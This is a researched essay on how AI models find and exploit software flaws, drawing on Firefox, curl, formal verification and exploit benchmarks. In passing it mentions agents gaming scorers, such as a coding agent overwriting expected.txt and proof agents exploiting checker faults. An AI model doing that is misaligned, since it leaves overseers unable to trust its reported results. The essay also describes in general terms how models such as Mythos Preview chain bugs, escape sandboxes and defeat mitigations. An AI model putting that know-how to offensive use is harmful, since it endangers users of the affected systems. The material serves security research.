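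One of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla published works in much this way. A table cell in a web page can span several rows, and a span of zero means all the remaining rows. Firefox stored the span in 16 bits, which hold at most 65,535. It capped larger numbers, but the cap didn't apply to a span of zero, so a very large table overflowed the 16 bits. A small table with a span of zero runs the same code harmlessly. Growing it from ten rows to ten thousand reaches no new code, so nothing guides the fuzzer toward larger tables. Fuzzers missed the bug for years, although a very short page can trigger it.

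Other bugs depend on the order of events. In a use-after-free, a program frees a piece of memory and later uses it again, when something else may be stored there. Mozilla's list includes a 20-year-old example in the code for XSLT, a language for reformatting documents. If one lookup started while another was still running, the program could rebuild the table both were using, and the first lookup would keep using the freed memory. Random input rarely produces this sequence of events.

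Like the sorting script's forged answers, some flaws cause no crash, so a fuzzer doesn't notice them. Mozilla found that an attacker who controlled a web page's sandboxed process could send a picture to the browser's privileged process and have it decoded there. This is a flaw because the privileged process shouldn't trust pictures from the sandboxed one, and an attacker could combine the flaw with a bug in the picture decoder. A searcher has to understand where the trust boundary is to notice the flaw.

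A model that reads source code can work out what conditions would make a suspicious line fail, then write a test that creates them. Human experts have always found bugs this way, but there are few of them and they work slowly. Mozilla wrote that it had seen no bug from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Fuzzing and reading therefore miss different bugs, and years of fuzzing a program are weak evidence of what a good reader would find.

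### One scan of curl

curl is the best test of whether careful maintenance eventually leaves a program with few bugs, because AI systems have searched it repeatedly and its maintainers publish the failures along with the successes. It is a small program, with about 176,000 lines of C, installed more than 20 billion times in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its developers had fuzzed it for years, run several code analysers continuously and put it through a number of paid audits. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had also led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities.

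Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos, but somebody else ran the scan and sent him a report, which he received on 6 May. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. He and curl's security team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which they rated low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs without security consequences, nearly all of them genuine. It listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

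Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the tools he had used before, though he thought all the modern AI tools were far better than traditional analysers. He also pointed out that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. Hackaday suggested that the result might reflect the maturity of the code. If so, later searches should also find little.

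### Five months later

The table shows how many vulnerabilities curl's maintainers published with each release of 2026.

| Version | Month | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 8.18.0 | January | 6 |
| 8.19.0 and 8.20.0 | March and April | 12 |
| 8.21.0 | June | 18 |
| 8.22.0 | September | 9 |
| 8.23.0 | October | 24 |

The January and June figures come from Stenberg's release notes, and Stenberg described June's as a record for a single release. The figure for March and April is the difference between the running totals. September's count, from Stenberg's *25 years on Apple computers* (2026), leaves out one flaw in a companion script. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced 22 for October, but the final number was 24. curl's developers had fixed at least two of those 24 in the September version and published them later, so the split between the last two releases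 isn't exact.

The prediction that little was left to find was wrong. Three releases after the May scan, the maintainers had published 51 vulnerabilities, including the one Mythos found. That is about 290 per million lines of code, compared with about six in an estimate based on the scan alone.

Many of the 51 flaws were already in the code when Mythos scanned it. curl's public records list the range of versions that each flaw affects. The records for September and October show at least 17 flaws that the scan missed, counting only those present in the versions both before and after it. The most serious flaw of the year brings the total to at least 18. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time. It was a use-after-free in the code that uploads data over HTTP/2, a common protocol for communicating with websites, and it could let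 attackers run their own code. Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026) reports that it affected every version from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0. The May report listed HTTP/2 among the areas it had covered.

AI found most of the October flaws. In a press release, AISLE (2026) said it found 18 of the 24. curl's records support this claim but don't fully confirm it. Of 14 flaws published on 14 October, they credit 11 to AISLE's researchers, one jointly to Anthropic and a finder listed as "Luna with Claude", and two to other individuals. AISLE's total doesn't establish who found the serious flaw. In the same press release, Stenberg praised the company's accuracy and the "team of skilled humans" behind its findings, so these results shouldn't be attributed to a model working alone. The June flaws had a wider range of finders, listed in curl's records as AISLE, a group called AntAISecurityLab, a code security team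 at Microsoft and several independent researchers.

Fuzzing had also been missing flaws that do not make curl crash, which account for 11 of the same 14 October flaws. One let a proxy, a server that relays traffic, trick curl into giving it a password meant for the destination website. Another could erase curl's saved list of sites that require an encrypted connection.

After the May scan, other searchers found far more bugs in curl than Mythos had, so curl was not nearly clean, and Stenberg's doubts about Mythos have held up fairly well on this program. But a single scan, run by someone else with settings he didn't choose, is weak evidence for ranking the tools in general, and the same model found hundreds of bugs in Firefox.

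### Whether the searches are running out of bugs

*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, by AISLE's chief scientist, Fort, quotes a 24 August post about curl in which Stenberg wrote that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Only three vulnerabilities were then waiting for the next release. Within days, AISLE had reported six more that went into that release. AISLE says it submitted 29 findings in August and the maintainers accepted 28 as valid. Stenberg then asked the company for a full review, and its other 18 vulnerabilities appeared in October.

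Two of the best tools available had stopped finding anything before a third found 24 vulnerabilities. An empty list therefore shows only that one tool has reached the limit of what it can find, and many bugs may remain. The small overlap between different models' findings in Unit 42's tests supports this. Measuring whether a program has fewer bugs over time requires changing the tool or model occasionally.

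The release counts can't show diminishing returns either, because the rate of fixes tripled in the spring and had hardly fallen by autumn. In January the maintainers published six vulnerabilities after a cycle of 63 days, or about three for every 30 days. In June they published 18 after 56 days, or nearly ten for every 30. The September and October figures are best combined, because curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Daniel Stenberg had warned on his blog's index page, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, that held-back reports might arrive all at once afterwards. Together the two releases fixed 33 vulnerabilities in 112 days, or about nine for every 30.

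More searching could have kept the rate steady even as the supply of bugs shrank. A steady rate would mean that the supply was barely shrinking only if the same people had searched equally hard all year, and they didn't. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says that many good reports began arriving around March, and the autumn figures depend heavily on one company's review.

New code also adds bugs. Stenberg counted about ten changes a day to curl over the past year. Some of the flaws fixed in 2026 are very old, including one that SecurityWeek traces to a version from March 2001, but the serious HTTP/2 flaw entered in a fairly recent version. Mozilla argued that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. The first claim is surely true of code that doesn't change, but the second depends on whether developers remove bugs faster than they write them. For that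 reason, Mozilla plans to have its system check each change as programmers make it, and curl already uses AI to review proposed changes.

Better evidence would come from running the same system at the same cost after every round of fixes, then running a different one to see what the first had missed. curl may soon provide some of this evidence. At the end of October it joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic repeatedly scans important open-source projects, and Stenberg received the service's first message on 5 November.

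### Many bugs or few serious ones

Defenders had already audited and fuzzed Firefox and curl, but within months AI systems found hundreds of remaining bugs in Firefox and dozens in curl. Hardened code of this kind had more bugs than its owners' records suggested. These results weaken the case for dismissing simulator exploits because defenders have already searched hardened software.

Serious flaws in curl seem to be rare, however. All 14 October flaws in the records above are rated low, and the June release had 14 low and four medium. The maintainers had published only two high-severity flaws between 2021 and the HTTP/2 flaw, so several times as much searching has so far added only that one. A typical low-rated flaw requires an unusual setup, such as a particular encryption library, an old protocol that few people use, or an application that calls curl's functions in a strange order. On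 this evidence, years of care had removed most flaws from the parts of curl that attackers can easily reach, but left some in the parts that are harder to reach.

Mozilla rated two-thirds of the 271 Firefox bugs high, a much larger share than in curl, but the two projects' severity scales measure different things. Mozilla rates a bug by the type of memory error and how easily a web page could trigger it, while curl's maintainers judge the likely consequences. Curl's maintainers gave low ratings to several use-after-free errors that Mozilla might well have rated high if a web page could trigger them. A browser also constantly runs untrusted programs, so attackers can reach far more of its code than of curl's.

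A report from Mozilla suggests that design changes protect code better than repeated searches for bugs. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with shared template objects that the privileged part of the browser relied on. Mozilla stopped fixing these cases one at a time and made the objects unchangeable. According to its logs, AI models tried this escape many times and the change stopped them. Separating the scorer from the agent had a similar effect in the evaluation harnesses.

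Failures like these seldom get published. Anthropic reported on its own model, AISLE sells the system it was describing, and Mozilla was working with Anthropic. AISLE says it has found more than 500 vulnerabilities in over 100 programs in a year, but doesn't say how many programs it searched. The empty results for curl are public because Stenberg chose to write about them, and AISLE repeated them because they made its competitors look weak. Because of this selection, nobody can yet say how often an AI search of a well-kept program finds something serious. The five claims reduced to one in May suggest that this rate might look quite different if every search were reported. The selection casts little doubt on the bugs themselves, since maintainers with no stake in the models confirmed and fixed them.

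## What remains to be found in memory-safe and formally verified code

Firefox and curl show how many bugs repeated searches of C and C++ code can miss. Programmers can instead rule out whole classes of bugs by using a memory-safe language or by proving that a program meets a specification. If every design leaves something out, a capable searcher should still find flaws in such programs, mainly in the assumptions behind the language or the proof.

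### What memory safety leaves to the programmer

Rust prevents memory errors in two main ways. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use the memory after freeing it. When a program calculates a position in a list as it runs, the compiler adds a check that stops the program if the position is past the end. A mistake that would let an attacker take over a C program then usually only stops the Rust one, though stopping a server still cuts off its users.

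Neither protection concerns who is allowed to do what. Suppose a file server written in Rust has one function for downloading files and another for deleting them. Both should check that the user owns the file, but the programmer forgets the check in the delete function. Any user can now delete anyone's files, although every memory access is correct.

Faults like this occur in any language. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes Anthropic's search of 25 large projects in C, C++, Java, PHP and Python. In all 11 projects meant for logged-in users, people who hadn't logged in could reach code that should have been closed to them. In one case, a setting made clients prove their identity with a certificate, but a second setting that was supposed to delay that check switched it off. The flaw lasted 21 years. Many of the nearly 500 issues were less serious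 because they only exposed code in which an attacker might find a bug.

Memory errors can also come from Rust's "unsafe" blocks, as in the one vulnerability behind Google's density figure. Reviewing only those blocks can miss these errors, because a block may rely on a length that ordinary code calculated elsewhere. A mistake in that calculation can make the block write past the end of its memory.

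The compiler can also have bugs. It may accept code it should reject, or translate a correct program into machine code that does something else, which engineers call a miscompilation. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026), who had worked on compilers for a decade, described using AI to look for miscompilations. An update a few days later estimated that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, had cut the cost of finding each medium- or high-severity bug to perhaps a fifth of what it had been, with very large error bars.

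### The study of logic bugs

A logic bug breaks a rule a program should follow, such as that decompressing a file returns exactly the original data. Programmers call such rules invariants and often don't write them down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* summarises Anthropic's December 2026 comparison of four ways for AI to find logic bugs.

The test used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd (three) and Brotli (one). Image-png is written in Rust, so memory safety hadn't prevented its eight bugs.

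The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix and withheld the fix. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a bug counted as rediscovered if any input made the unrepaired and repaired programs give different results. Each method had three runs at each bug and needed to succeed in only one. The researchers told the model which rule the bug broke in the informed trials, but it had to work that out from the code in the blind trials.

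| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by AI | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

In an informal proof, the model writes a step-by-step argument that the code obeys its rule, and a step that fails may reveal a bug. Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would produce a particular result. Like fuzzing, it has trouble finding bugs that don't cause a crash.

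The researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning, though a model could also find one by luck. The fuzzing runs were allowed the same number of inputs and almost never succeeded, so luck probably explains few of the model's successes.

Mythos 5 found nearly every bug once it knew what the program was supposed to do, so the hard part was working that out. Anthropic's researchers named "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge, though newer models are better at it. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

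Some of that improvement could be memorisation. To check, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it claimed to remember invented bugs about as often. Opus 5 and later models each recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards.

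Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model. Sonnet 4.5 found none of these, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five (56 per cent). Mythos 5.2 also found ten of the other 12 (83 per cent). Its higher rate on those 12 may reflect memorisation, or the bugs may have been easier, since Opus 4.5 also did better on them, finding four even though it recalled none. The improvement between models on the nine unrecognised bugs is better evidence of greater ability, though nine is a small number.

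The runs also found 316 other bugs, all in older versions of the same projects. Maintainers had already fixed or already knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A language model verified these findings and removed duplicates, so the total is less certain than the results on the 21 known bugs.

### New flaws in the tools that supply the guarantee

The researchers also applied these methods to current software. They reviewed the code of Caliptra, a "root of trust" built into a chip to check other firmware before it runs, and found a flaw in its update process that could have let it run unverified firmware. Caliptra's developers write its firmware in Rust, which does not stop an update procedure from skipping a check.

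Code review also uncovered a flaw that let anyone with an ordinary Mac account take ownership of certain files and gain full control of the computer. The files were outside System Integrity Protection, a macOS feature that protects important system files even from administrators. The developers had patched both flaws before Anthropic published its report.

The researchers also used informal proofs to find dozens of type-safety issues in Rust's compiler and over 100 bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. A type-safety issue lets a program treat one type of data as another, such as a number as a memory address. One of the Rust bugs let code with no unsafe blocks use memory after freeing it. The maintainers were still working on a patch for it when the report appeared.

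Software that relies on a compiler or verifier for its safety may have no other protection against the errors the tool is supposed to catch. Linux, for example, lets people load small programs into its kernel, such as ones that measure network traffic, and uses the eBPF verifier to check that each program is safe before it runs. If the verifier wrongly accepts a program, that program runs with the kernel's powers and could read or change any memory on the machine. Some of the 100 bugs may have milder effects, such as making the verifier reject a safe program. Many systems also let only privileged users load these programs, which reduces the number of people who could exploit a mistake.

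The compiler flaw endangers only Rust programs that contain the unusual code the compiler mishandles, and programmers seldom write such code by accident. The larger risk is that someone writes it on purpose. A stranger could submit such code to an open-source project without using any unsafe blocks, and a reviewer who trusted the compiler might not look for a memory error.

### What a proof covers and what it takes for granted

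If a specification for the sorting program required only that its output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the names in the input, but even that wouldn't forbid the program from changing expected.txt.

A proof also depends on a model of the machine, a mathematical description of what each instruction does to memory. If the real processor behaves differently from the model, the proof doesn't apply to it. Finally, users have to trust the proof checker, the program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones.

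Metz pointed out in a *New York Times* article on companies developing AI for verification that someone must write the specification first, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the main limit is writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the logic-bug study supports their argument, because Mythos 5 did much better once someone told it the rule.

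In a case Tolmach and Klaus discuss, Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software toolkit's code in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but a proof about such a description covers the running code only if the description matches it.

That match can be hard to guarantee even for experts. Anthropic's FlashProve, which produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model wrote a particular reply, exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team doesn't promise that the three agree, so someone has to compare them by hand.

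"Formally verified" can therefore describe very different guarantees, a complaint Keles (2026) makes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Readers need to know which property the proof establishes and whether it covers a description of the software, the source code or the compiled program.

### The 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says such work used to take experts years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

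The libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, and Claude started from their existing fuzz tests. It turned them into precise statements that the compiled program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every input under 64 MB. It then wrote proofs for 239 of the tests' entry points, and the Rocq proof checker accepted them. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a negligible fraction of them.

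The proofs came to about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction. Nobody could read them all, so confidence in the result depends on the statements being proved being the right ones and on Rocq checking the proofs correctly.

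Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, because a proof can't go through while a counterexample exists. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, lists some of them:

- a counter that dropped below zero and could make a decompression program write outside its memory;
- an image-decoder error that appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory;
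- a read outside permitted memory that depended on the order of operations on files;
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML documents;
- a logic error that let someone get round a restriction on loading files.

The proof does not cover bugs that occur only above the size limit. If triggering the image-decoder error had taken 65 MB, the proof would have been valid even with the bug present.

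The other limits matter more for an attacker. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, so they don't rule out bugs that occur when two parts of a program use the same data at once. They cover code compiled for RISC-V processors, while most phones and servers use other processors. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler, but anyone who compiles the same library for another processor has to trust the compiler again. The proofs also cover only the ways the fuzz tests call each library, and an application may call it differently.

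A proof that a program can't crash doesn't rule out flaws that cause no crash, such as 11 of the 14 flaws in curl's October records. According to OpenNET, Anthropic had Claude prove a stronger property of the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code, namely that it follows the published description of the zlib format.

Claude could not complete proofs for some programs, so the 123 libraries aren't a random sample. Anthropic has released selected proofs and the trusted components they rely on, and has invited outsiders to check them.

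Proofs can also reveal bugs that a capable AI reviewer misses. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. The company, which has been verifying parts of the Monad blockchain since early 2025, was reporting on its own work, but the result makes sense because a complete proof has to cover the difficult cases that a reviewer can pass over without noticing.

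### How verified programs have failed

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of zlib that its developers had verified in Lean. According to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code, and the two bugs found were both outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs use while they run, which the proof had assumed worked.

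A specification can be wrong even when the code is right. Symbolic Software (2026), a consultancy in dispute with the verification company Cryspen, reports an example from Cryspen's code for a new encryption standard. One step expands a small number y, stored in d bits, by multiplying it by 3329/2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. Computers can do this by adding half the divisor and then dividing and rounding down:

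(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) ÷ 2^d

The specification added 1664, the constant for the reverse step, which divides by 3329, instead of 2^(d−1). With d = 1 and y = 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives 1664 ÷ 2, or 832. The running code used the correct constant. No valid proof could show that the code matches this formula, so the verification can't have connected the two at this point. A programmer who trusted the specification might have changed the correct code to match it.

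Proof checkers have also had bugs. Kleppmann wrote in *Prediction* (2025) that a checker is small and itself verified, so it is "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" it. Nine months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying check marks beside a short, bogus proof of the theorem, whose genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. An error in the tools around a checker's core could mislead people who rely on the check marks, even if the core never accepted anything false.

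The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code behaves as its specification describes, assuming that the compiler, the processor and some hand-written low-level code were correct. A later proof showed that one program running on seL4 can't learn another's secrets, but it didn't cover leaks through timing. Spectre recovers secrets by timing memory reads, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

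### Assumptions in proofs and in simulators

In the zlib and seL4 examples, the danger comes from something the proof doesn't cover, much as the hide-and-seek agents exploited an assumption that the simulator didn't enforce. This supports the view that every design leaves something out, although a few published failures aren't enough to estimate how often verified programs fail.

The assumptions behind the verified libraries leave much less open to attack than those behind a simulator. A simulator's designer usually discovers an assumption when an agent violates it. Anyone using the 123 libraries can read in advance that the proofs cover only single-threaded programs and inputs under 64 MB, and can reject larger files or test the uncovered parts separately. Within those limits, if a proof is valid, even a stronger searcher can't find a counterexample, a guarantee that no part of the hide-and-seek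 arena had.

A specification can still contain omissions that nobody has noticed, because its writer, like the simulator's designer, has to think of everything that matters before the search begins. A single omission can also do more harm in a shared tool, since a flaw in Lean's runtime could affect many verified programs at once, whereas the box-riding bug affected only one game.

AI-written proofs add a further risk. An agent rewarded for every proof that a checker accepts has a reason to exploit faults in the checker, just as a coding agent may exploit a scoring script. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns against assuming that work is good just because it is formal. Running each proof through a second checker, written by different people, would make such an exploit much harder. A second checker wouldn't help if the agent had also written the specification and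 made it too easy to satisfy.

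## The distance from a bug to a working attack

An agent that finds the flaw in the sorting script only has to overwrite expected.txt to get full marks. A browser bug usually gives an attacker much less, such as a crashed tab, and turning that crash into control of the victim's computer takes several more steps. The danger from the hundreds of Firefox bugs depends on whether AI systems can complete those steps too.

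### From a crash to control

An attacker who wants to take over a computer through a memory error generally has to:

1. make a program fail, usually by crashing it;
2. turn the failure into a small, repeatable power over the program's memory, such as reading a few bytes that should be out of reach;
3. extend that power to any part of the memory;
4. use it to make the program run the attacker's own instructions;
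5. get from that program to the rest of the computer, if the program has few powers of its own.

In an unprotected program, one bug may be enough for the first four stages. Getting past ASLR usually takes a second bug, and getting out of a sandbox takes another. Browsers have several layers of confinement: V8's sandbox, another around the process that runs the page, and the operating system's barrier between ordinary programs and its kernel.

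The finished attack also has to be reliable. A simulator lets an agent fail millions of times, but a failed attack on a real browser may crash it and alert the victim, so the attacker may get only one try.

Attackers can exploit some bugs without going through most of these stages. For example, ASLR and stack canaries don't protect a file server that fails to check who may delete files. Among production bugs, logic errors like this are the most similar to the flaw in the sorting script.

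ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test on V8, shows where AI models fail in turning a bug into a working attack. It gives a model a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, so the model doesn't have to find the bug, and then checks for 16 abilities grouped into five tiers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model could trigger the 41 flaws. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model on the scoreboard to run its own code did so on two, with the help of proprietary software built around it.

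The models therefore differed far more in exploiting bugs than in triggering them, and they differed most in getting past a protection that V8's developers had added. Even complete success in this test gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab, with the outer layers of defense still in place.

### The protections that Mythos Preview faced

Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview show a similar gap. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They graded the worst crash it produced from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5, or about one tier 5 crash for every 60 in the two lowest tiers.

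Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, one in tier 3 and no hijacks. The newer model caused a little over twice as many minor crashes, and it could also complete an attack. A forecast based on the number of bugs found would have missed most of this change.

The ten hijacked programs were "fully patched", meaning that the developers had fixed the flaws they knew about. We can't tell from this which mitigations were on. Carlini and colleagues write elsewhere in their report that all the exploits they discuss worked on fully hardened systems with every defence enabled, but a footnote makes an exception for their best-known result.

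Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits twice. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the processor's state in 29 more attempts. According to the footnote, both models were attacking a test program that imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the browser's process sandbox or other extra layers of protection. The 181 successes are counted by attempt, so several may have used the same flaw. The results show that Mythos Preview had become very good at the middle stages of an attack, but not that it could take over a computer running Firefox.

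Carlini and colleagues claim complete attacks on browsers. In one, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In another, just opening a web page let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel. The model found the first bugs and combined them without help, but the researchers then worked with it to make some of the attacks more serious. Outsiders couldn't check these claims in April because the vendors hadn't yet fixed the flaws. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports, which can later prove that it had the reports but not that the attacks work.

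The results on the Linux kernel are more informative, because they include failures. In several thousand scans, Mythos Preview found flaws that let an attacker write to memory, many of them reachable over a network. It couldn't turn any of these into a working remote attack, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. When it started as an ordinary user already logged in to the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four vulnerabilities. A logged-in user can reach much more of the kernel than a stranger on the network, so the difficulty of turning a bug into an attack depends partly on what access the attacker already has.

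Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of those, or more than a fifth of the original list. The two attacks they describe in detail each took a day or less and cost under $2,000. Both need a network permission that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users. In a few cases, the model referred to published accounts of how to exploit the flaw.

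Some of Mythos Preview's most impressive finds went no further than the early stages. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, the most serious it found there in a thousand runs, only crashes the machine. Carlini and colleagues thought the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The model also found a memory error in a program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared computers. That program is written in a memory-safe language but uses some unsafe operations. The model failed to build a working attack from the error.

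### An unprotected path through FreeBSD

Mythos Preview completed a remote attack on FreeBSD, an operating system that runs many servers. A 17-year-old flaw in the kernel's file-sharing service let a stranger on the internet take complete control of a machine running that service. The model found and exploited the flaw with no human help after the first request.

Two mitigations would ordinarily have made this attack much harder. FreeBSD's developers compile the kernel with stack canaries, but the setting they chose adds a canary only to functions that contain an array of characters. The faulty function used an array of whole numbers, so it had no canary. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise the address where its kernel is loaded, so the attacker didn't need a second bug to find that address. Carlini and colleagues write that every mitigation that would normally stand in the way "happens not to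 apply on this particular codepath".

FreeBSD's kernel is production code, and its developers had taken precautions. But this one path was hardly better protected than a simulator, and a single memory error led to control of the machine. The attack therefore supports the view that every design leaves something out, but it is weaker evidence about how AI copes with working mitigations. The same model had failed to attack Linux from the network.

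Carlini and colleagues say that from reading the source code they might have expected canaries to make this flaw unexploitable, and that only the attempt to exploit it revealed that the canaries were missing. An AI system that can attack hundreds of files will find such gaps more often than a human expert who starts with the most likely targets. How hard a system is to break depends more on its weakest reachable path than on the average strength of its defences.

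### ExploitGym with mitigations off and on

Anthropic chose which attacks to describe, so a benchmark with a fixed list of flaws gives a better idea of the usual effect of mitigations. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, an AI agent was given the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent then had two hours to use the flaw to run code with privileges it shouldn't have had, and to prove it by retrieving a secret value. A second AI system checked that the agent had used the intended flaw.

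The researchers first ran the tasks with the mitigations they were studying switched off, then switched them on and re-ran the tasks each agent had solved. For V8 these mitigations were ASLR and the engine's inner sandbox. For the kernel they were address randomisation and a limit on which parts of the kernel an unprivileged program can reach. The table gives the number of tasks solved with mitigations off and then on.

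| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

Even with mitigations off, the best agent exploited only 17 per cent of the flaws, and with mitigations on it exploited 5 per cent. Mitigations protected less well against stronger models. They stopped all the attacks by the four weakest models, 94 per cent of GPT-5.4's, 83 per cent of GPT-5.5's and 71 per cent of Mythos Preview's, so a test on last year's models would have overstated how well mitigations work.

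These percentages are rough. Each agent had one attempt per task, and some of its successes probably wouldn't have recurred on a second attempt even with the mitigations still off, so part of the drop may be chance. The two-hour limit also understates what Mythos Preview can do. When Wang and colleagues gave it six hours with mitigations off, it was still solving new tasks at the end. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many.

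Success rates also depend heavily on the choice of flaws. Mythos Preview took control of V8 through 51 per cent of the flaws in ExploitBench but only 9 per cent of those in ExploitGym with mitigations on. ExploitBench took its flaws from a tracker of V8 exploits, supplied the patch and allowed several attempts. ExploitGym withheld the patch and drew partly on crashes found by fuzzers, which often don't lead to a working attack. A typical bug from a long AI-generated list is probably more like those in ExploitGym.

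An attacker doesn't need any particular bug, so the chance of exploiting a given bug understates the chance of breaking the program that contains it. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret value in 210 tasks but used the flaw it was given in only 120 of them. For Mythos Preview, the figures were 226 and 157. In the other cases, the agent usually noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the given one, and sometimes it gave up on the given flaw and searched the program for another. Finding other flaws was easier because the targets were old versions with known flaws.

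Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken mitigations that work by making attacks tedious, because a model can get through the tedious steps quickly and cheaply. They expect hard barriers to hold up better, including KASLR, the kernel's version of ASLR. The evidence suggests that KASLR doesn't fit well in that group. Agents got past it in some of the ExploitGym tasks, and Mythos Preview did so in its own attacks on Linux by using an extra bug. The strength of a barrier like KASLR depends on how easily an attacker can find that extra bug, and AI systems have become much better at finding bugs.

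### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI assesses its models against a set of capability thresholds that it calls the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, set out in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

- it can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention";
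- it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

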